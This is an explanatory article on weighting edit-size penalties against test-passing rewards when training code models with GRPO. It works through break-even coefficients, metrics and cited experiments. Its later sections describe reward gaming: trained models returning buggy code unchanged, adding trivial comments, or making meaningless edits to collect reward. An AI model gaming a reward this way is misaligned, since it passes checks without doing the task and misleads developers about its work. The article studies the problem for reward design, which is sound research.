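# Weighting minimal-change penalties against test-passing success in code training

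## What is traded off when a code model is trained to pass tests with small edits?

Code models are language models that write and modify computer programs. Developers usually finish training them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because attempts are easy to score. Many tasks come with unit tests, short checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, describes the usual method for code, which is to run the model's answer against a fixed suite of tests and use the outcome as the reward. In the simplest version, an answer earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

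A reward for passing tests depends only on the finished program. When repairing existing code, a model can correct the one faulty line or rewrite the whole function around it, and if both versions pass, both earn a reward of 1. Researchers call it over-editing when a model changes more code than a correct fix requires, even though the result passes the tests. In 2026 several groups tried to curb over-editing by adding a minimal-change penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the edit grows. The penalty coefficient multiplies this term and so sets how much edit size matters relative to passing tests. If the coefficient is tiny, the model keeps rewriting more than it needs to, but if it is huge, a long repair that works can score lower than a failed one.

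### One bug and two repairs

Take a function that should add up a list of prices:

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
        s += prices[i]
    return s
```

Python numbers list positions from 0, so this loop skips the first price, and `total([5, 7, 2])` returns 9 instead of 14. Changing the `1` to a `0` repairs it. A model might instead return this:

```python
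def total(prices):
    if prices is None:
        return 0
    if not isinstance(prices, list):
        prices = list(prices)
    s = 0
    for i in range(0, len(prices)):
        s += prices[i]
    return s
```

Suppose the tests check that the three prices above sum to 14 and that an empty list gives 0. Both repairs pass. The longer one contains the same correction plus four lines that no test requires. It also changes the function's behavior, so that a missing list now produces a total of 0 instead of stopping the program with an error.

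In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave several commercial and open models a function with a one-line boundary error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion and resampling, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

### How GRPO turns test results into updates

Most of the training experiments on edit size use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm.

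1. Sample a group of answers to the same task from the current model. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 per question.
2. Score each answer with the reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Update the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule and a term that keeps the model near a reference copy limit how far each update goes.

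Suppose the group for the pricing task has four answers: the one-line fix, the bulky fix, an edit to the wrong line, and the original code returned unchanged. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training pulls the model towards the answers that passed and away from the rest of the group.

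If the reward depends only on passing tests, training reinforces a one-line fix and a fix with four unnecessary lines equally when both pass. GRPO with a single score per answer also applies that answer's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word, symbol or fragment of text), so the four unnecessary lines receive as much reinforcement as the correction itself.

Once the model solves a task every time, the test reward no longer distinguishes between its answers. Four passing answers have a mean reward of 1, so each advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the reward then provides no gradient, and the same holds when every answer fails. A penalty on edit size breaks the tie among passing answers, but the division in step 4 then changes the chosen coefficient's effective weight.

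### Measuring the size of an edit

Penalising edit size requires choosing a unit for it. The simplest is the number of changed lines. Most studies build on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts these operations in lines and divides by the number of lines in the buggy program to get what it calls edit cost. Zhu and colleagues strip out comments and formatting, then count the operations in tokens of the function body and divide by the length of the longer version.

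Even a perfect repair has to change some code, so Zhu and colleagues measure excess edit distance, which is the distance from the buggy code to the model's repair minus the distance from the buggy code to the known minimal fix. They know the minimal fix because they made the bugs by corrupting correct programs, so reversing the corruption gives the reference repair.

Edit precision is the share of edited lines that were needed to repair the fault. For each bug that the edit repairs, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) finds the smallest part of the edit that still repairs it. It counts those lines as needed, up to the length of the reference fix plus a small tolerance, then divides the total across all repaired bugs by the number of lines the model edited. The tolerance keeps a valid fix that runs a line or two longer than the reference from counting as over-editing.

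Applied to the two repairs of the pricing function, the measures come out like this:

| Measure | One-line fix | Bulky fix |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | yes | yes |
| Changed lines | 1 | 5 |
| Edit cost (lines, divided by program length) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Normalised token distance | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Excess token distance | 0 | 0.46 |
| Edit precision | 100% | 20% |

Pass rate, or Pass@1, is the share of tasks on which one sampled answer passes all tests. It treats the two columns as equal.

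The same coefficient penalizes an edit differently depending on the unit used to measure the edit's size. If the measure divides changed lines by program length, five changed lines count as 1.00 in a five-line function and 0.05 in a hundred-line file. If it only counts changed lines, they count as 5 in both. Ke and colleagues concede that their ratio treats one changed line in three the same as ten in thirty, though the larger change is arguably more work for a maintainer.

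### What happens to edits when only the tests count

Ke and colleagues trained models with GRPO on two repair tasks, one in Python and one in the hardware description language Verilog, and rewarded only correctness. Accuracy and edit cost both rose during training. Edit cost eventually passed 0.6, meaning the edits equaled more than 60% of the lines in the original program.

Ke and colleagues tested the same models before and after training on separate benchmarks, and report how often an answer both passes and changes no more than the reference fix does. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, the pass rate on Verilog rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, while the share of answers that were both correct and minimal fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. On Python, the pass rate rose from 86.3% to 89.8% and the correct-and-minimal share fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. The 3-billion-parameter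 model's correct-and-minimal share fell similarly on Verilog. On Python it barely moved while the pass rate rose from 53.8% to 80.5%, so nearly all of the added successes changed more than the reference fix did. Reformatting does not explain these results, because the researchers removed comments and layout before measuring.

*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the edits a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made to programs with single-line bugs as it was trained only to pass tests. At first, the number of edited lines rose and fell with the pass rate. Once the pass rate began to level off, the mean edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines, while the pass rate rose only slightly.

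Their held-out tests give a more mixed picture:

| Model | Pass rate, before → after | Mean edited lines | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 35.8% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 43.9% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 49.8% → 43.2% |

After training, two of the three models made slightly smaller edits, but precision fell in all three. Test-only training therefore does not always make edits longer than the untrained model's. The evidence better supports the claim that it raises the pass rate without making repairs more precise, and that edits can grow unchecked during training. Zhu and colleagues provide weaker evidence. Their correctness-only model had an excess distance of 0.189, against 0.050 for the same model trained with an edit penalty. They give no matching figure for the untrained model, so the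 comparison shows that the correctness-only model's repairs were bulky, but not that they grew during training.

The reason edits grow is less clear. Ke and colleagues think the model makes large changes to hit on a correct program instead of locating the fault. That may be right, but it fits poorly with a measurement by Zhan and colleagues. In the untrained 4B and 9B models, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass, with a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.14. It does follow from the arithmetic of GRPO that a test-only reward has no term to reduce edit size once long answers also pass.

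A simpler remedy is to ask for small edits in the prompt, which works to a degree. Zhu and colleagues added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, and across 50 model settings Pass@1 rose by 2.3 points while the mean excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, about two thirds of its original value. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* also instructed models to make minimal edits, but GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76% of the tasks with an edit precision of 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model that Zhan and colleagues tested on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, passed 86% at a precision of 61.5%. The remaining gap between pass rate and precision, though smaller, gives developers a reason to put edit size into the training reward.

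### Why reviewers care

In most software projects a person reads a change before accepting it, and the usual tools display changes line by line, so every needless line adds to the reviewer's work. Zhu and colleagues tested whether their measure, excess distance, reflects this effort. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. Among the pairs where a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess distance 94.8% of the time. However, a large excess is not always waste, since about 18% of the clear cases in a separate audit of 100 high-excess repairs were valid alternative fixes.

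Larger pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents also tend to fare worse on GitHub, where maintainers merge them or turn them down. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged requests tend to change more lines and touch more files. An analysis by Destefanis and colleagues, summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that larger requests were less likely to be merged for every agent it covered. Size seems to be more closely related to review effort than to the final decision. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) ties review effort to the amount and spread of the change, and acceptance more to how the author frames it. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that size tracks the number of comments better than the time to merge. Big pull requests often attempt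 harder things, so these correlations don't show how much of the effect comes from unnecessary lines.

A smaller drawback of test-only training is that it can slow generation. Some systems speed up a model by guessing that its output will copy the input, which works well when most of the code stays the same. Ke and colleagues found that test-only training cut such a system's speed by up to 35%.

### Putting edit size into the reward

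The reward is built from the test result T, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the edit size s, in whatever unit the designer has chosen. It should favour small repairs without losing too many successful repairs. Designers have three main ways to build such a reward.

With a **fixed coefficient**, the reward is T − λs, where the penalty coefficient λ stays the same throughout training. With λ = 0.1 and edit cost as the measure, the one-line fix to the pricing function scores 0.98 and the bulky one 0.90, so GRPO now gives the shorter fix a higher advantage. In this form the penalty is ungated, meaning it also applies to failed attempts.

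A **gate** applies the penalty only when some condition holds, usually that the answer passes. One simple version is T × (1 − λs), which gives every failed answer a reward of 0, whatever its size. Ke and colleagues use a stricter gate that also requires a large enough share of the group to pass. A gated reward still needs a coefficient, but it affects only the rewards of answers that pass.

**With a constraint**, the designer sets a limit b and trains the model to maximise the average of T while keeping the average of s at or below b. The standard method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty coefficient that rises during training while edits are too large and falls when they are comfortably within the limit. Zhan and colleagues, describing existing rewards for localised debugging, mention only linear and gated combinations. Someone still has to choose b, but it is measured in lines or tokens,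 which a developer can picture.

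## How large can the penalty be before it outweighs passing the tests?

When the coefficient λ on edit size is fixed, the break-even edit size is the size at which an edit that passes the tests scores the same as one that fails them. Under the reward T − λs, a passing edit of size s scores 1 − λs and a failed edit of size f scores −λf. These are equal when s = f + 1/λ, so a passing edit scores lower than a failed one if it is more than 1/λ larger.

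When λ = 0.1 and the penalty is based on edit cost, a working repair scores the same as a failed answer that changed nothing only if the repair changes ten times as many lines as the program contains, which hardly ever happens. If the penalty is based on the number of changed lines, the scores are equal at ten lines, the size of an ordinary bug fix. Under that measure, λ must be below 1/50, or 0.02 per line, for a working 50-line repair to beat a failed answer that changed nothing.

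Some rewards give every failing change the same score, whatever its size. If a failing change earns b and a passing change earns a minus λ times its size, the two score the same when the passing change has size (a − b)/λ. Doubling a, b and λ together doesn't alter this break-even size, so a published λ means little without the value of a − b.

### A reward that breaks even at 0.3

Zhu and colleagues trained with a reward in which the penalty can outweigh passing the tests, at an excess edit distance well within the range of ordinary repairs. A repair gets −0.2 if it fails the tests or Python cannot parse it, and 0.1 − e if it passes, where e is its excess edit distance. The penalty has a coefficient of 1 and is gated, so it applies only to passing repairs. Before the penalty, a pass scores 0.3 more than a failure, so a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failed one,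 as they note.

For the pricing function from the previous section, the rewards are:

| Answer | Passes | Excess | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | yes | 0 | 0.10 | +0.265 |
| Bulky fix | yes | 0.46 | −0.36 | −0.195 |
| Edit to the wrong line | no | – | −0.20 | −0.035 |
| Code returned unchanged | no | – | −0.20 | −0.035 |

The bulky fix works, but training pushes the model away from it more than five times as strongly as from either failure. This does little damage while the one-line fix is in the group, because most of the update goes towards making that fix more likely. But if the bulky fix is the only one of the four answers that passes, its reward is the lowest in the group, so training makes the three failures more likely.

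An excess of 0.3 is fairly little code. Functions in Zhu and colleagues' main benchmark average 110 tokens over about ten lines. In a function of that length with a one-token bug, a model reaches the break-even point by adding about 48 unneeded tokens, or four to five lines.

Commercial models often exceed this threshold. Zhu and colleagues sorted 8,195 passing repairs from five leading models by excess distance, and 2,036 (about a quarter) were above 0.3. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a mean excess of 0.438 when the prompt did not ask for small edits, so its average passing repair would score −0.338 under this reward. A model that started training with edits this large would score higher by failing every task.

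### When a lower pass rate earns more

Even below the break-even size, the penalty can outweigh some passes. Suppose a model passes with probability p and its passing repairs have a mean excess of e. Its expected reward is

p(0.1 − e) + (1 − p)(−0.2) = p(0.3 − e) − 0.2.

Now compare two ways of repairing code. A cautious strategy passes half the time with a mean excess of 0.02, and a freer one passes 80% of the time with a mean excess of 0.15:

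| Strategy | Pass rate | Excess | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.28 − 0.2 = −0.06 |
| Freer | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.08 |

With a coefficient of 1, the cautious strategy has the higher expected reward, although it solves 30 fewer tasks in every hundred and the freer strategy's typical repair is only halfway to the break-even size. Most developers would not want that trade. With a coefficient of 0.5, the freer strategy has the higher expected reward, at −0.02 against −0.055 for the cautious one. The two tie at a coefficient of about 0.82.

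The tie can be calculated for any pair of strategies. If G is the gap between a pass and a failure, two strategies with pass rates p₁ and p₂ and mean excesses e₁ and e₂ earn the same when

λ = G(p₂ − p₁) / (p₂e₂ − p₁e₁).

A developer can set a limit on λ by deciding the most passes they would give up for a given reduction in edit length, then solving for λ. This limit is more useful than the one the break-even size gives.

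On paper, the penalty coefficient that Zhu and colleagues used is harsh, because small reductions in edit size raise the reward substantially. For a model that passes 78% of tasks with a mean excess of 0.05, which is about where their trained model ended up, cutting one token from every passing repair of a 110-token function raises the expected reward as much as 2.8 extra percentage points of pass rate would.

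### What happened in training

Zhu and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. They took programs from DeepCoder, a public collection of coding problems, and added one to ten small faults to each, such as a flipped comparison or a shifted index. They trained on 4,141 of the corrupted programs, sampling 16 repairs for each.

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with methods that use no running reward. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the known minimal fixes. A variant, rejection-sampled fine-tuning, generated eight repairs per program, kept those that passed and trained on the three with the smallest edits. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trained the model on pairs of passing repairs to favour the smallest edit over the largest. They tested each model on 400 programs with the kinds of fault used in training and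 on 400 with 20 other kinds, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`.

| Method | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, new faults | Excess, new faults | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
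| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to undo particular faults, and its pass rate halved on new ones. Its excess on the new faults is slightly negative because about a fifth of its correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference fix. Reinforcement learning matched DPO's pass rate on new faults with a little over half of DPO's excess. It was also the only method that did not lower the score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark.

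That table omits the untrained model, but a repeat of the experiment with exactly one fault per program includes it. The untrained model passed 74.5% of the tasks with an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate to 75.3% and cut the excess to 0.024. DPO cut the excess further, to 0.013, but lowered the pass rate to 64.0%. The formula above gives an expected reward of 0.008 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and −0.016 for the DPO model. So even at a coefficient of 1, DPO's smaller excess doesn't make up for a pass rate 11 points lower.

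The result held for larger Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, where excess distance fell steadily during training while the pass rate held or rose. Zhu and colleagues also tested the trained models on single-method Java bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real bugs, although the training tasks included no Java. The 4B model's excess distance fell from 0.114 to 0.060 and its pass rate from 7.4% to 7.0%. The 14B model's excess distance fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and its pass rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. The models solved so few bugs before or after training that a moderate loss on harder repairs might not show in the pass rates.

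### Removing parts of the reward

To see what each part of the reward contributed, Zhu and colleagues trained the same 4B model with different versions and tested it on the new kinds of fault:

| Reward | Pass rate | Excess distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
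| Tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The complexity score measures how much branching and nesting the repair adds. Including it in the reward made edits larger, and the researchers suspect the score is too coarse for bugs this small.

Adding the edit penalty to the test reward cut the excess by almost three quarters, and the pass rate rose by 4.7 points. Nothing else in these runs affected the excess nearly as much. The rise in pass rate is less certain because it amounts to 19 of 400 tasks, and each rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the safer conclusion is that the penalty didn't lower the pass rate.

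The results for the edit-only and full rewards differ by even less, at three tasks and 0.020 of excess. Zhu and colleagues also retrained with the full reward and fewer samples per task. The excess was 0.050 with the usual 16 samples, 0.030 with eight, and 0.046 with four. Excess can therefore change by about 0.02 even when the reward stays the same.

A model trained with a reward for edit size alone still passes 77.5% of its tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mostly to how they built the dataset, in which a correct solution is one with minimal edits. That explanation depends on how the edit-only run scored failures, which the paper does not specify. The appendix gives the −0.2 failure score only for the default reward.

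It is unclear from the published description whether failures in the edit-only run kept their reward of −0.2 or earned −e, as passing repairs did. If they kept −0.2, the break-even size dropped from 0.3 to 0.2, but test results still determined which repairs avoided the fixed penalty. The "edit only" label would then be misleading, and the high pass rate would be unsurprising. If failures also earned −e, the best possible answer was to return the buggy code unchanged, since any fix requires an edit and is penalized for it. A model that fully learned this would produce no passing repairs. The first reading fits the result better, but while the question is open, the edit-only row is poor evidence that a size penalty can work without a test reward.

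### Why a harsh coefficient did no visible harm

Because the penalty applies only to excess distance, a repair as small as the reference gets the full 0.1 whether it changes one token or twenty. Penalizing total edit size would also reduce the reward for necessary changes.

The necessary edits were also small. In the main benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, the reference fix changes 1.6 tokens on average, about 1.7% of the function, and half of the fixes change a single token. Nearly every task therefore has a working repair far below the break-even size, and the untrained model already came close to such repairs. In the single-fault repeat, its mean excess was 0.089, less than a third of 0.3, and it passed about three quarters of the tasks. So most groups of 16 samples should contain a short, working repair that training can reinforce.

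Zhu and colleagues also repeated the training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With the largest LoRA they tried, the model passed 79.7% of the tasks with an excess of 0.051, almost the same as with full training, which suggests that it had little to learn. They conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference the model can pick up and not a new skill.

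Training didn't really force a choice between the cautious and the freer strategy, because small edits and correct edits were largely the same on these tasks. The experiment shows that a coefficient of 1 is safe in such cases. It can't show where the coefficient becomes too large, because Zhu and colleagues tried only 0 and 1.

These conditions hold less well for work on whole repositories, where there is often no single known fix to subtract. Some of the extra edits there are also useful. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Hu, 2026) examined coding agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and found that 61% of the edits that went beyond the developer's own fix added tests and another 13% added documentation. A penalty on raw patch size would discourage both.

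### A mild penalty that stopped learning

The break-even size can also make a penalty look safer than it is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction*, Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2018) trained a small neural network to repair students' C programs that would not compile. The network moved a cursor through the program and inserted, deleted or replaced punctuation. It received a reward of 1 when the program compiled and 0.045 for an edit that fixed at least one error. It lost 0.005 for each step and 0.025 for each edit. The edit penalty was included because every edit required running the compiler, not because anyone had to review the result.

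Ignoring the penalty for steps, the break-even point is 1/0.025 = 40 edits. The finished system made about seven edits per program, well below that. But when Gupta and colleagues trained the network purely by trial and error, it made no progress in 1.5 million attempts. It tried only about five edits per program, too few to find out which ones worked. With the edit penalty set to zero, the same network learned to resolve nearly 70% of the error messages in that time.

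The expected reward of a single edit explains the cause. If an edit fixes an error with probability q but leaves others in the program, its immediate expected value is 0.045q − 0.025. This is positive only when q is above 56%, and a network that starts with random edits is far below that. Because the penalty was ungated, it applied to every failed edit, while the network could almost never earn the reward of 1.

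Gupta and colleagues' second solution was to keep the penalty and demonstrate repairs to the network for a tenth of the training programs. The network then learned to resolve about 90% of the errors. Modern code models start out far more capable than this network. On tasks that they almost never solve, however, the same arithmetic applies to any ungated penalty, and the model may stop attempting a fix.

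### Capping the penalty

One way to keep large working repairs above failures is to limit the total penalty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, do this in a system for repairing whole repositories. They score a patch as

credit for applying cleanly + credit for the share of tests passed − γ × min(η × size, r_max).

Here η is the penalty per unit of size, r_max is the cap, and γ weights the whole penalty. The penalty grows linearly with size until it reaches the cap, and then stays there. It also applies to failing patches.

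If the penalty that Zhu and colleagues used were capped at 0.25, the lowest score for a passing repair would be 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, which is still above the −0.2 for a failure. The bulky pricing fix would rise from −0.36 to −0.15, so training would no longer favour failed answers over it. However, repairs with excesses of 0.3 and 0.8 would score the same, which would remove the pressure to shrink the largest edits. The cap would not change the comparison between the cautious and the freer strategy if all their repairs have an excess below 0.25, and the cautious one would still score higher, at −0.06 against −0.08.

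Partial credit makes it harder to set a safe cap on the penalty. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, a patch that passes nine out of ten tests earns only a tenth less test credit than a complete repair. To guarantee that every complete repair scores higher than such a patch, the largest possible penalty, γ × r_max, must be less than a tenth of the full test credit. With a hundred tests, the cap would need to be ten times smaller.

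*BOOSTAPR* is an example of a capped design, but it provides no evidence that the cap works. Li and colleagues give no values for γ, η or r_max, so readers cannot calculate the break-even size of the reward. They also never train without the penalty for comparison. Their full system raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 17.8% to 40.7%, but that gain comes from the whole pipeline, and the benchmark results don't report patch size. The penalty also affects training indirectly, because a second model learns to predict the score from the patch alone and its predictions supply the reward.

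### Multiplying instead of subtracting

A reward can also multiply the test score by a score for edit size instead of subtracting a penalty, as in *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks are requested changes to Rust functions, taken from real pull requests, so each edit can be compared with the developer's own. The size of an edit is D = (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). The size score is 1/(1 + 0.33x), where x is the model's D divided by the developer's. An edit as large as the developer's keeps 75% of its test score, and larger edits keep less.

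The product never falls below zero, so any edit that passes every test outscores one that doesn't compile. But the test score again gives partial credit: 0.2 for compiling, 0.4 for the tests the old code passed and 0.4 for the tests it failed. Unchanged code earns 0.6 if it compiles, with almost no deduction for size. An edit that passes every test scores less than that once x exceeds about 2, which means roughly 1.4 times the developer's characters and 1.4 times the lines.

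Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, with this reward. Its edits shrank by about half, and the share that passed every test rose on code written by four of the five models in the study. On code by Qwen3.5, for example, the share rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. The trained model also returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of its answers, though every task called for a change.

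## When does the penalty teach a model to change nothing?

The smallest possible edit is an empty edit, which returns the code unchanged and is the right answer when the program is already correct. If the program has a bug, an empty edit fails, but under a size penalty it can score higher than any other failure, and sometimes higher on average than trying to fix the bug.

### When an attempt pays

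Under the ungated reward T − λs, a model that returns buggy code unchanged scores 0, because it fails the tests with an edit of size 0. Suppose it attempts a repair of size s instead, which passes with probability p. If a pass is worth v, the attempt has an expected reward of pv − λs. This is above 0 only if

p > λs / v.

With a coefficient of 0.5, an edit size of 0.4 and a pass value of 1, the threshold is 0.2. If the model's attempts at a task pass 5% of the time, each attempt has an expected reward of 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, so the empty edit is the better choice.

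The break-even size from the previous section applies only to repairs that work. At a coefficient of 0.5, such a repair scores higher than an empty edit until its size reaches 2, five times the size in the example. But the penalty applies to every attempt, and the model earns the reward for passing only when the attempt works, so it can learn to change nothing even when its edits are smaller than the break-even size.

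Hard tasks suffer in two ways, since their repairs tend to be longer as well as less likely to pass. With the same coefficient:

| Task | Edit size | Chance of passing | Threshold | Expected reward of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one-line fix | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Hard, long fix | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 |

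Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely, without the model calculating those rewards. If hard tasks share features, such as long functions or unfamiliar libraries, the model can learn to leave code with those features alone.

A developer can also use the formula to set the coefficient λ. Attempting a task has a higher expected reward than changing nothing as long as λ is below pv/s, so the third task in the table is worth attempting only if λ is below 0.125.

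### Groups in which every answer fails

Whenever every answer in a group fails, GRPO can teach the model to change nothing even if the coefficient is tiny. By the formula alone, such a coefficient seems safe, because at λ = 0.001 attempting that same task has a higher expected reward than changing nothing if the attempt passes more than once in 2,500 tries.

In such a group each reward is just −λs. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

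A = (mean size − s) / standard deviation of the sizes.

The coefficient appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Take four failed answers of different sizes:

| Edit size | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 0.001 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty) | 0 | 0 | +1.34 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.0002 | +0.45 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.0004 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.0006 | −1.34 |

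Training software usually adds a very small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only when the penalties are about as small as that constant.

Groups like this are common on hard tasks. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that every answer fails is 44% in a group of 16 and 81% in a group of four. They also occur on easier tasks. Zhan and colleagues analysed a run on programs with single-line bugs and found that all six answers failed in 14% of groups.

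For a rough calculation, suppose a group of 16 contains one empty edit and 15 attempts of equal size, each with a 5% chance of passing, and the penalty coefficient is tiny. All 15 attempts fail in about 46% of such groups, and the empty edit then gets an advantage of about 3.9, the same as a single passing repair would get among 15 failures. In the other groups, at least one attempt passes and the empty edit counts as an ordinary failure, usually with an advantage of about −0.26. The empty edit's advantage averages about +1.6, so training makes it more likely.

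In this example, the average turns negative only when attempts pass more than about 14% of the time. Under the expected-reward formula, the threshold was close to zero, so standardisation has made a negligible penalty substantial. If the failed edits vary in size, the empty edit stands out less and the threshold is lower.

Collapse is still not certain. Training also reinforces any repair that passes, so the pass rate may climb above the threshold before the model settles on empty edits. GRPO also can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If the model never returns the code unchanged, the update favours the smallest failed edit instead, which might be a reworded comment.

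With a gate on passing, the model learns nothing from an all-failing group. Researchers often call this a collapse too, meaning that the advantages have vanished, but this differs from learning to change nothing.

Research on answer length offers a loose analogy. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model on problems it could not solve. The reward stayed at zero throughout, yet the length of the shortest answers collapsed. They attribute this to the term that keeps the model near its reference copy. There was no length penalty, so the result isn't evidence about edit penalties, but it does show that a minor term can steer training when the main reward gives no signal.

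### Partial credit for doing nothing

Some rewards give partial credit for the share of tests that pass. In a working repository, most tests pass before the model edits the code. If 98 of 100 tests already pass, unchanged code scores 0.98 and a perfect repair scores 1 before the penalty, so the value of the repair is only 0.02. With a coefficient of 0.1 and an edit size of 0.4, the penalty is 0.04. The threshold probability λs/v is then 2. Since no probability exceeds 1, even a repair that is certain to work scores less than an empty edit.

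Giving credit to any patch that applies, as Li and colleagues' reward does, has a similar effect. A patch that adds one comment applies cleanly, breaks no tests and is very small, so it earns nearly all of the reward other than the credit for fixing the bug.

Unchanged code also does well under the reward that Zhong and colleagues used, earning almost 0.6. An edit as large as the developer's own earns about 0.75 if it passes every test, but only 0.45 if it compiles and breaks nothing but fixes none of the failing tests. If these were the only two outcomes, attempts would have to succeed about half the time to earn more on average than unchanged code. Partial fixes would lower that figure, and attempts that do not compile would raise it.

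Scoring the tests relative to the untouched repository removes this reward. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, did this when they trained a 35-billion-parameter model to fix issues in Python projects and prove properties of the required behaviour. They scored each patch as

share of the issue's failing tests that now pass − share of previously passing tests that now fail + 3 if the patch fixes all of the former and breaks none of the latter.

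The score cannot fall below −0.4. A patch that adds only a comment gains no tests and loses none, so it scores 0. A complete repair scores 4, and this large gap also makes attempting a repair worthwhile at lower success rates. Ma and colleagues did not penalise edit size, but if they had added a penalty of 0.2 for a typical patch, an attempt would be worthwhile when its chance of success was above 5%.

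Other reward functions from October 2026 also give unchanged code a score of 0. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) multiplies the share of requested tests that pass by a gate, which is 0 if any previously passing test fails. A patch that passes 3 of 12 requested tests scores 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but breaks one old test scores 0. *WEAVE* (2026) adds credit for the requested behaviour and subtracts a penalty for broken tests.

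Partial credit can also work against collapse if the model gets it only for fixing failing tests. Suppose every answer in a group fails, but one of them fixes a third of the failing tests. It scores 0.33 minus its size penalty, so it ranks above the empty edit as long as the penalty is below 0.33. Ma and colleagues compared graded and pass-or-fail rewards on a related task, writing programs with machine-checked proofs. In otherwise identical runs, the success rate was 93.5% with the graded reward and 71.0% with the pass-or-fail reward. They attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, because a graded reward can still rank those attempts.

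A penalty for empty edits makes a trivial edit score better than none, but it doesn't make a real attempt score better than a trivial one. Ma and colleagues deducted 0.5 when the model submitted no edit and 0.25 when its patch did not apply, but a patch that adds only a comment still scores 0. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) deducts 0.2 for an empty patch only when the agent chooses to finish, and it treats any successful file edit as a sign that the patch is not empty, so a one-character change would pass the check.

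Models can learn to make trivial edits when a reward favours them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's coding teams, describes a bonus for answers with several separate edits. Some of the models trained with it added meaningless changes such as trivial comments. That bonus favoured more edits, the opposite of a size penalty, but a penalty for making no edits would also give models an incentive to add meaningless ones.

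### Collapse in actual training runs

The arithmetic clearly implies that a size penalty can teach a code model to submit empty edits, but few reports directly show this. The closest cases all differ from the prediction in some way.

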